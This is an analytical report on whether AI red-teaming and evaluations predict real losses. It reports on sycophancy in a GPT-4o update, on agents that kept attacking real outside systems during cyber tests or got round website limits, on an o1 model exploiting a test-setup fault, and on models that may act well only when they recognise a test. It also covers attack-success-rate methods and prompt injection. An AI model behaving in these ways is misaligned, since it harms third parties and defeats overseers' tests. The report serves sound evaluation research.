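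When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before any of these incidents, it warned that the system sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". Detailed legal tests came later. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked language models specific questions about US federal court cases, and the models gave false answers at least 58 per cent of the time. A follow-up, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found false information in 17 to 33 per cent of answers. A lawyer in the *Lacey* case used tools from Thomson Reuters about a year after that study appeared.

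Companies therefore sold these products with a known fault, which isn't necessarily reckless. A tool that is wrong one time in five can still save a lawyer time if the lawyer reads every case before citing it. Checking for the model's errors is already part of a lawyer's job, and in *Mata* the cover-up mattered more than the original mistake. Testing the model alone can measure how often it invents a case, but not how often a busy lawyer will miss it.

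Developers still test for invented facts. Anthropic reran conversations in which older models had gone wrong and found that Opus 4.6 invented facts clearly less often than Opus 4.5. But a lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer errors in court if many more lawyers use the tools.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The most serious alleged losses are deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. Seven more lawsuits followed in November. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, and three were brought by people who allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions and harmed them psychologically. The plaintiffs in all seven also allege that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o, the model involved,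 and cut short its safety testing.

OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. It argued in its court filing that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he had bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI called the November cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

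OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for harmful replies about self-harm, and its 2024 system card listed emotional reliance on the model as a subject for further study. But in August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable over a long conversation, and the lawsuits describe conversations that went on for months. A test that sends one alarming message and grades one reply would probably miss this decline.

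A GPT-4o update showed a clearer gap in the tests. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI's account of the failure, attributes it to new training signals, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy (flattering agreement with users) in check.

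The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the evaluations it used to make that decision measured sycophancy. Yet suitable methods had been public since at least 2023, when *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al.) found the behaviour in five leading AI assistants, including two from OpenAI. These testers noticed a problem that the scores missed, which is good evidence for keeping human testers and giving their doubts some weight against the scores.

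The April update can't have contributed to Raine's death, because he died two weeks before OpenAI released it. The episode shows what OpenAI's tests omitted, but it doesn't show that sycophancy caused the deaths in the lawsuits. A test could have measured how readily GPT-4o flattered people or agreed with their delusions, but not whether a different reply would have saved a particular person, which is part of what the courts have to decide.

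In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 includes scores for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions. Developers added these tests only after people had reported serious harm.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, safety testing caused several incidents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. These included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI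 says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the company found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive information. At least two of the organisations didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic had not yet contacted one of the three when it published its findings, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. The known costs are mainly the time several companies spent investigating,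 and none has published a total.

Anthropic took full responsibility for the incidents. It said they happened because a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that helped run the tests, left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026)). The models' instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation with no internet access.

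The models' behaviour also mattered. CyberScoop reports that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued, while Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs that its target was real but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. The three had different targets, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that better model behaviour can limit the damage from a setup mistake. Still, none of the three could have reached an outside organisation without the internet connection.

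OpenAI had published a warning in September 2024, when its system card for the o1 model described a cybersecurity test in which the model got round a fault in the test setup by using a part of the system that the testers had not meant it to reach. That incident stayed inside OpenAI's infrastructure. Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident to test two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reports that both took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at "concerning rates". They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so it is hard to know what they would do on a real network. Anthropic also points out that the original tests lacked the safeguards on its released products.

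In October, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases, in which Claude had submitted real online forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for internal evaluations. PBS quotes Anthropic's defence that developers test models before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". That uncertainty is a good reason to test models, and it is equally a reason to check first that the tests can't reach anyone else's systems.

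### What testing the model could have shown

| Case | Earlier published test | Could a test of the model alone have revealed the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Yes, of the same model in similar situations | Partly: the risky behaviour, but not the powerful token or the missing undo |
| Replit | Of agents in general | Partly: the disregard for instructions, but not the shared database |
| Arup | Of software for detecting fakes | No |
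| Binance | None known for the tool | No, because the danger depended on the tool's access |
| Invented citations | General warnings at first, detailed tests from 2024 | Yes, apart from whether lawyers would check |
| ChatGPT | Of self-harm replies; sycophancy only in outside research | Yes for sycophancy and for weaker safeguards in long conversations, but not for their effect on a user |
| Test environments | A warning in a 2024 system card | Partly: the models' persistence, but not the open connection |

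Sycophancy is the clearest example of poor test coverage, because OpenAI had no release test for it even though other researchers already knew how to measure it. But nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that tests for offensive text had taken the place of a sycophancy test. The company was relying on evaluations and user ratings that looked good.

In the cases of invented citations and Opus 4.6, companies released products after they or others had found the relevant problem. Deciding what to do with the results would have helped more than further testing. Anthropic, for instance, could have told every company building on its model to keep stray access tokens out of the agent's reach. Opus 4.6 was also more cautious than the model it replaced, so withholding it might have left customers with a worse model.

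The fixes also suggest where testing would have been most useful. Replit separated its databases, Railway delayed deletions, and Anthropic disconnected its tests from the web. Each change limits the damage whatever the model does, and a tester with access to the whole system could have seen beforehand that it was needed. But companies may choose such fixes because they are quicker than retraining a model, so they are only moderate evidence about the causes.

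These six cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how common such failures are or which type costs most. The Binance theft was about 250 times the size of the Arup fraud, so leaving it out would change any ranking by cost. The selection also favours victims who spoke publicly, as Crane and Lemkin both did within days.

Such cases also can't show whether testing reduces losses. Suppose that 200 companies test their agents for accidental deletion and four of them later lose a database, while 50 companies don't test and four of those lose one. The failure rate would be 2 per cent with testing and 8 per cent without it, but news reports would describe four failures in each group, as if testing made no difference. Calculating the rates requires a count of the companies that lost nothing, which news reports don't cover.

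## Whether test results predict harm in use

To find out whether better test scores go with smaller losses, researchers would need loss data and comparable test scores for many systems. Attack success rates, the most common scores in red-teaming research, often aren't comparable across systems.

### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate the same quantity, and each must be a valid measurement of it. A drug trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail the first condition and could not show which drug was better, however many patients took part.

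The attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under terms the testers set. They have to specify what counts as a success, which harmful requests they care about, and the conditions of the attack, including how many attempts the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define the rate ambiguously and omit the calculation from the released code.

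Their main example is an earlier comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The newer attack varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and the older one adds a string of odd characters to the request. The newer attack's inventors reported success rates of 89 per cent for their own attack and 31 per cent for the older one. But they generated 392 replies to each request with their own attack and used software to select the most promising one, while they generated only one reply with the older attack. If a request has a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98 per cent.

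For any request with a chance *p* of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

Suppose that a chatbot gives a harmful reply to each of a tester's requests 2 per cent of the time:

| Attempts per request | Expected attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 392 | More than 99.9% |

The chatbot is the same in every row.

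Repeated attempts can also distinguish two systems that score the same on a single attempt. One chatbot might always comply with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while another complies with each of the 100 a fifth of the time. Both score 20 per cent on one attempt. If each request is tried 50 times and a single success counts, the first still scores 20 per cent and the second almost 100. Chouldechova and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when they sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20 per cent under most settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random.

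Repeated attempts may account for much of the success of sophisticated attacks. The researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each at a very random setting, and succeeded with 83 per cent of them. In another study, which used a different grader, the best of 17 specialised attacks reached 88 per cent against the same model, and most of the others stayed below 60 per cent.

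Whether a test should allow one attempt or 50 depends on the attacker. Someone alone with a chatbot can resend a request many times, whereas a criminal who hides instructions in an email to a company's AI assistant may get only a few chances before somebody notices. A deployer needs a rate that matches its own situation, and published rates often don't.

Two rates can estimate the same quantity and still be invalid measurements of it. A common fault is that requests labelled harmful are harmless. The 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbade. The study that used these requests had reported success rates above 80 per cent in that category, but those rates are poor evidence that the models were dangerous.

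Graders' mistakes can also create a difference where none exists. If *a* is the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

**measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)**

Suppose that attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and that the grader is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. For the first system, it recognises 90 per cent of the successes but counts 30 per cent of the failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60 per cent. For the second, those figures are 76 and 16 per cent, so the measured rate is 46 per cent. Grader errors can differ between systems in practice. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 found that their graders often mistook one of its safe ways of replying for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

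Red-teaming can still be useful. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that only aim to show that a failure can happen. If a tester got the invented company's agent to delete customer records even once, the company would have enough reason to remove the agent's access to the backups without knowing how often the failure occurs.

### Whether the model's help makes a difference

Even a valid attack success rate shows only that a model produced harmful text, not that the text gave anyone uplift over an ordinary web search. To measure uplift, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the model alone, and people with the model. The second condition shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's answers. The main result is a ratio:

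**uplift = performance with the model ÷ performance without it**

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. But in a small study, one lucky participant could make the ratio infinite. The paper finds that existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, often had too few participants or lacked a comparison group.

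*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later and much larger experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. Both groups could use the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five laboratory tasks chosen to resemble work that could be misused. Each person worked alone, without instructions, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the researchers had the safety filters turned off.

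Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Other measures slightly favoured the models. In the most basic core task, growing cells, 69 per cent of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with the models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

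During the trial, participants with access to the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. On one test of virology knowledge, the average score rose from 5 to 28 per cent. The models gave no clear advantage on a test that required long answers, where the unassisted group scored 58 per cent and the assisted group 53.

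Both results can be right, because answering a question about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. A language model can supply a missing fact, but a person still has to do the laboratory work. Together the studies are good evidence that people can manage less in a laboratory than a high benchmark score, or even a large improvement in their answers, would suggest.

The laboratory results don't show how much newer models help, since developers have released several generations since the summer of 2025. A trial like this takes months, so by the time it ends, stronger models have usually replaced the ones it tested. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using trials of earlier models to establish how the two are related. That might eventually work, but researchers would first need many trials, and Hong and colleagues' result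 shows that a forecast from benchmarks alone could have been badly wrong.

Uplift trials could also help show how much fraud depends on AI. Volunteers could try, with and without a model, to win the trust of consenting participants who had play money to protect. The results would still need to be checked against real thefts, but they would be better evidence than a count of the scam messages a model writes on request.

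### Turning incidents into tests

Researchers can start with failures that have already happened and check whether any test resembles them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. A search of 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, news reports and court records, found 602 candidates, and merging duplicates left the 487. Each record has a supporting quotation and labels for what triggered the event, what kind of system was involved, and whether anyone suffered a real consequence. Kumar and colleagues are using the records as starting points for new red-team scenarios.

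| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw that somebody reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A researcher's demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The last two rows make up 59 per cent of the records but include only five cases of real harm. A tester who treated all 487 records as equally good evidence of danger would therefore mostly be repeating other testers' work.

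In 336 of the records, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of these (24 per cent) involved real harm. That share isn't a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. It also depends on who publishes, rising to 40 per cent when the ten largest sources are left out.

Kumar and colleagues then compared the registry with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection cases. By their mapping, the benchmark covers three of the registry's twelve kinds of system: office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. Every case also involves an attacker, but the registry includes accidents that need none, such as the Replit deletion. An agent could resist all 1,054 attacks and still delete a company's customer records by mistake. To test for that risk, testers would have to vary the agent's workload, its permissions and the condition of the systems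 around it, and see whether the company could recover.

This is clear evidence of a gap in InjecAgent, but InjecAgent is only one benchmark, built to test prompt injection. OpenAI's recent tests for data loss and unauthorised transactions already cover some of what it misses. Kumar and colleagues also couldn't analyse which gaps cost most, because too few of the registry's records include financial losses. The registry excludes deepfakes and most jailbreaks that only produce text, so it can't be used to compare harm from offensive replies with harm from agents' actions. One person assigned most of the original labels, and the second reviewer could see them. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

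### Putting a price on an agent's actions

In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) estimate losses directly from a record of what an agent did. They argue that an insurer can't set a price based on the model alone, because the same command may be harmless in a test environment and ruinous at a bank. They therefore price each run of an agent, taking account of the customer, the task and the agent's actions.

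Fixed rules first rate each action by how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the run it comes, and how clearly the agent caused the result. The rating for irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. Further rules combine the ratings with the value of the customer's assets to estimate the chance of a loss and its size. With a fixed loss, the expected insurance claim is

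**p × v × (1 − r) × the smaller of (S − D) and C**

where *p* is the chance of a loss, *v* the extent to which the evidence ties it to the agent, and *r* the share that the customer agrees to bear. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* the deductible (the first part of any loss, which the customer pays) and *C* the most that the insurer will pay. The claim is zero if the loss is smaller than the deductible.

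Suppose a run at the invented company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting records worth $4 million. The policy has a $100,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the agent is clearly responsible, and the company bears no further share. The expected claim is $1,000 and the expected loss is $4,000, so a score that predicted claims perfectly would leave out three-quarters of the expected loss.

Xu and colleagues tested their method on 25,000 simulated runs for four types of customer. A price based only on the product differed from the expected claim by $17,700 on average, while a price based on the whole run differed by $569. The researchers' own rules also generated the losses that the prices had to match, which makes the improvement less impressive. Experts audited 300 runs and left 295 of the rules' labels unchanged. That supports the way the rules sort runs, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge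 that it doesn't confirm the dollar amounts.

The method was also applied to 1,000 real runs of coding agents. Intervening in the runs where the expected saving exceeded the cost reduced the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of runs by 72 per cent. This required reviewing 19 per cent of the runs, compared with 51 per cent for an AI panel that achieved the same protection. The agents' actions were real, but the customers and losses were modelled.

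When used to identify risky runs among 5,000 coding runs, the ratings scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A more complicated statistical model, which was harder to explain to a customer, scored only 0.68. Both results are modest, so the large savings depend at least as much on the assumed costs as on predicting which runs will go wrong. Unlike AIVSS, though, the method produces an amount of money, which an insurer could later check against its claims.

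### Test scores as insurance data

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but AI agents are too new and change too fast for that to work well. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose using test results as "quasi-actuarial data" in the meantime. Evaluations under normal conditions would help insurers estimate how often a system fails, and red-teaming would help them estimate how bad a failure could be. Insurers would then adjust for how much the customer uses AI, its industry, its safeguards, and the chance that one fault harms many customers at once.

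Red-teaming has a more limited purpose than critics often assume. If testers try hard for a week and can't make an agent send money to a stranger, the insurer has some reason to expect smaller losses, but it learns little about how often real criminals will try.

The proposal relies on common standards, such as AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced in 2025 for businesses that use AI agents. To be certified, a company must adopt specified safeguards and reach set scores in tests that an outside evaluator runs and then repeats every quarter. The safeguards against invented facts include citations that users can follow and filters that check answers against sources. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three alternatives, including NIST's risk management framework, and find that only AIUC-1 requires particular scores. They liken the difference to measuring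 a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes.

A required score is useful only if it helps predict losses. Trout and colleagues report no data on whether companies with an AIUC-1 certificate make fewer or smaller claims. They expect insurers to learn which evaluations are most predictive as they audit customers and pay claims, and they warn that a poor standard could be unrelated to risk or easy to game. They disclose that Trout and two coauthors work for the company that maintains AIUC-1.

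The precedents are encouraging but indirect. American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with electrical fires, and its safety mark became a common condition for insurance. A German survey found that losses from cyber-attacks rose by about 70 per cent over four years among insured businesses and by 250 per cent across the economy. Insurers' security requirements may explain part of that difference, but careful businesses may also be more likely to buy insurance. Unlike an electrical appliance, an AI agent can change after it passes a test, because a company can alter its model, instructions and permissions in an afternoon.

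### Watching people use a system

Laboratory tests leave out much of what people do with AI. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) propose field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system repeatedly over days or weeks in a protected environment. Researchers would randomly assign people to different versions, record their conversations, and ask what they did as a result. Red-teaming would identify possible failures, and field testing would show how often they occur in regular use. *Reality Check* is a proposal and has no participants or results.

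Field testing would suit failures that develop slowly, such as the weakening of ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations. It could also show how many lawyers check a citation before using it. But people may like a harmful system, as some did in OpenAI's small trial of the sycophantic update, so researchers would need to measure what happened to users as well as whether they were satisfied.

Rare harms would still be hard to detect. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a field test with 2,000 people would have an 82 per cent chance of producing no cases. Participants in a protected environment also have no real money or data to lose, so they may take less care than they would at work.

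### The missing comparison with losses

No published study appears to have correlated red-team scores with later losses. Xu and colleagues come closest to putting a price on agents' behaviour, but they had to model the losses because, they note, no record of settled insurance claims for AI agents exists yet. Neither critics nor developers can therefore show whether current scores predict losses.

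Such a study would be hard to do even with full cooperation. Suppose 200 companies have, on average, a 5 per cent chance each year of losing a database, and the half with better test scores are half as likely to lose one as the rest. In an average year, about three companies in the better-scoring half and seven in the other half would lose one. By chance alone, the better-scoring half would have at least as many losses as the other half in nearly one year in five. A convincing study would need more companies, more years, or a more common outcome, such as attempted deletions that a safeguard blocked.

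The researchers would also need to test each system after its developer had fixed the known faults, and to record how much people used it and what it had permission to do. Otherwise a safer model might appear more dangerous than a less safe one because it had more access. Insurers are probably best placed to collect this information, since they can ask for test results before selling a policy and will hear about at least some of the losses afterwards.

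### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Red-teaming is meant to prevent catastrophic harms, so developers can't wait for enough losses to test whether its results predict them. They have to argue from indirect evidence instead, and outsiders can judge whether the argument is sound. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment was low. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its score is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

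In October, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

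The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Because they judged the report's argument without running their own tests, the review is weaker evidence about the models than about the methods.

METR had much more access to internal data for a second review, which covered the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but says it is plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both reviews cover models that existed in July, and the protection that comes from limited ability may disappear with the next model.

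## The case for testing harms that have caused few losses

Developers test for both catastrophes and offensive replies without a record of losses to justify the effort. Offensive replies make up a small part of recent incident counts, and the crime and insurance figures include no total for them. There are four arguments for testing for harms with few recorded losses. The testing may be the reason the losses are low, embarrassing output can cost money indirectly, a rare disaster can outweigh frequent small losses, and losses may come years after companies adopt a technology.

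### Harms that safeguards already prevent

The invented company's chatbot gave 2,000 offensive replies a year, which cost the company $20,000. Suppose a filter was already stopping 99 of every 100 such replies. Without it, users would receive 200,000 a year. At the same average cost, those replies would cost $2 million, ten times the expected loss from the deleted records. An analyst who saw only the company's accounts might recommend dropping the tests that keep the filter working.

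This argument assumes that the harm would be common without safeguards and that the safeguards work because somebody tested them. A low loss figure supports neither assumption, and OWASP's explanation of why prompt injection is rare in its records had the same problem. Checking the argument requires a comparison with a similar product that lacks the safeguard.

### Grok and its rivals

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence), comes close to being such a product. In late December 2025, people on Musk's social network X began asking Grok's public account to alter photographs of real women and children, often by removing their clothes. From 31 December to 8 January the account posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson,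 2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, gave a higher estimate of about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000, and sampling error alone makes the plausible range about 19,000 to 28,000. The group also counted people in swimwear as sexualised, so the 23,000 is not a count of illegal images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) nevertheless presents it as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images.

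The most useful comparison is a small Reuters experiment described in Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In January, after X had announced restrictions, nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round about two weeks later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests.

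This is good evidence for the first premise. Many people wanted such images, and three rival products show that a developer can keep its product from making them. Grok's own history also supports the premise, because the number of images fell sharply after X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, though some of the novelty may have worn off by then.

The evidence for the second premise is much weaker. The rivals may refuse because their developers chose to forbid such images, and nobody has shown how much red-teaming contributed. Grok's failure was also publicly known seven months before the flood, so revealing it did not require a better test. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 article in the technology publication 404 Media headlined "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X".

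The difference in refusals also can't explain the whole difference in harm. Grok posted its pictures directly to a large social network, and Musk drew attention to the feature by sharing an image of himself in a bikini. If Grok had refused, some users would have gone elsewhere, but probably far from all. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the practice on the message board 4chan, describes image models such as Stable Diffusion and video models such as Wan as worsening the threat. But one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Videos on a forum are not directly comparable with images from a chatbot, but the gap suggests that many of Grok's users would not have bothered with a less convenient tool.

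### Investigations, lawsuits and a new ban

Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia temporarily banned Grok (Reuters, 2026). Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. By mid-October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued a provisional finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

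The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle, who has studied the case, points out that none of X's three annual risk reports to the Commission mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November over non-consensual sexual images generated by Grok. The states allege that executives removed standard safeguards to win users, and they want civil penalties and the return of illegal profits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). SpaceX Super Intelligence replied that it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool (Rankin, 2026, in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). If the states are right,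 Grok did what its makers intended, and a red team could not have changed that by reporting the harm.

The European Union also changed its law, which Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links to the outrage over Grok. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems whose purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general systems if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a large company at €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A provider can hardly know whether an outcome is reproducible without trying to reproduce it, so the ban gives providers a legal reason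 to run this kind of test.

Most of the harm from intimate images generated without consent is not financial. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2 per cent of respondents said that somebody had generated such images of them. Few of those people would appear in a table of financial losses. A developer that cut its tests of sexual content because the recorded losses were small would be ignoring the harm to people who lost no money.

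### Embarrassment and market value

Offensive or wrong output can also cost a developer customers, provoke regulators and frighten investors. The usual examples are two falls in the share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company. One came on 8 February 2023, when the shares fell by nearly 8 per cent and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value, after journalists noticed an error in an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard. The chatbot had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which a telescope in Chile had taken in 2004.

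On 22 February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people, after users showed that it drew Second World War German soldiers as people of several races. Alphabet's shares fell again four days later, by about 4 per cent, or roughly $80 billion in market value.

Alphabet's first fall in market value was more than 100 times the $893 million in AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025, but the two figures measure different things. Fraud victims lose money they had, whereas market value is the latest share price multiplied by the number of shares, so a day's trading changes the value of every share, including those that nobody sold. Alphabet paid nothing when its price fell. Investors who kept their shares had recovered their losses from the first fall by mid-May 2023 and from the second within about a month. Those who sold at the bottom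 lost money, but the people who bought from them gained when the price recovered.

The cause of the falls in Alphabet's share price is also uncertain. Microsoft had presented an AI version of its Bing search engine the day before the first fall, so investors may have been worried about competition for Google's main business. The Nasdaq index fell by about 1.7 per cent on the day of the first fall. Alphabet's shares might have dropped even if Bard had answered the astronomy question correctly. Evidence that Google lost users or advertising revenue because of the mistakes would be more convincing than either fall.

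Fines would also be firmer evidence, because a company actually pays them. The Grok cases could eventually produce some large ones. Even then, this argument would support part of the critics' complaint, because a company that tests to protect its reputation has much more reason to look for failures that outsiders will notice than for those that only its customers will suffer.

### Rare catastrophes

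Suppose that one kind of AI misuse would cause $500 billion in damage, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any given year. Its expected loss is

**0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million a year**

This is a little over half of the $893 million in the FBI's figures, so on money alone the fraud still comes first. The order depends on the probability:

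| Chance per year | Expected loss a year | Share of $893 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | 560% |
| 1 in 560 | $893 million | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $500,000 | 0.06% |

Under other reasonable assumptions, the 1-in-1,000 catastrophe can have the larger expected loss. AI added only part of the $893 million, about $89 million on the lower of the two illustrative estimates given earlier. The catastrophe's expected loss is well above that, provided the 1 in 1,000 is also the chance that AI adds. If each death counts as a loss of $13 million, close to the value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the catastrophe's expected loss exceeds even the full $893 million once it also kills about 30,000 people.

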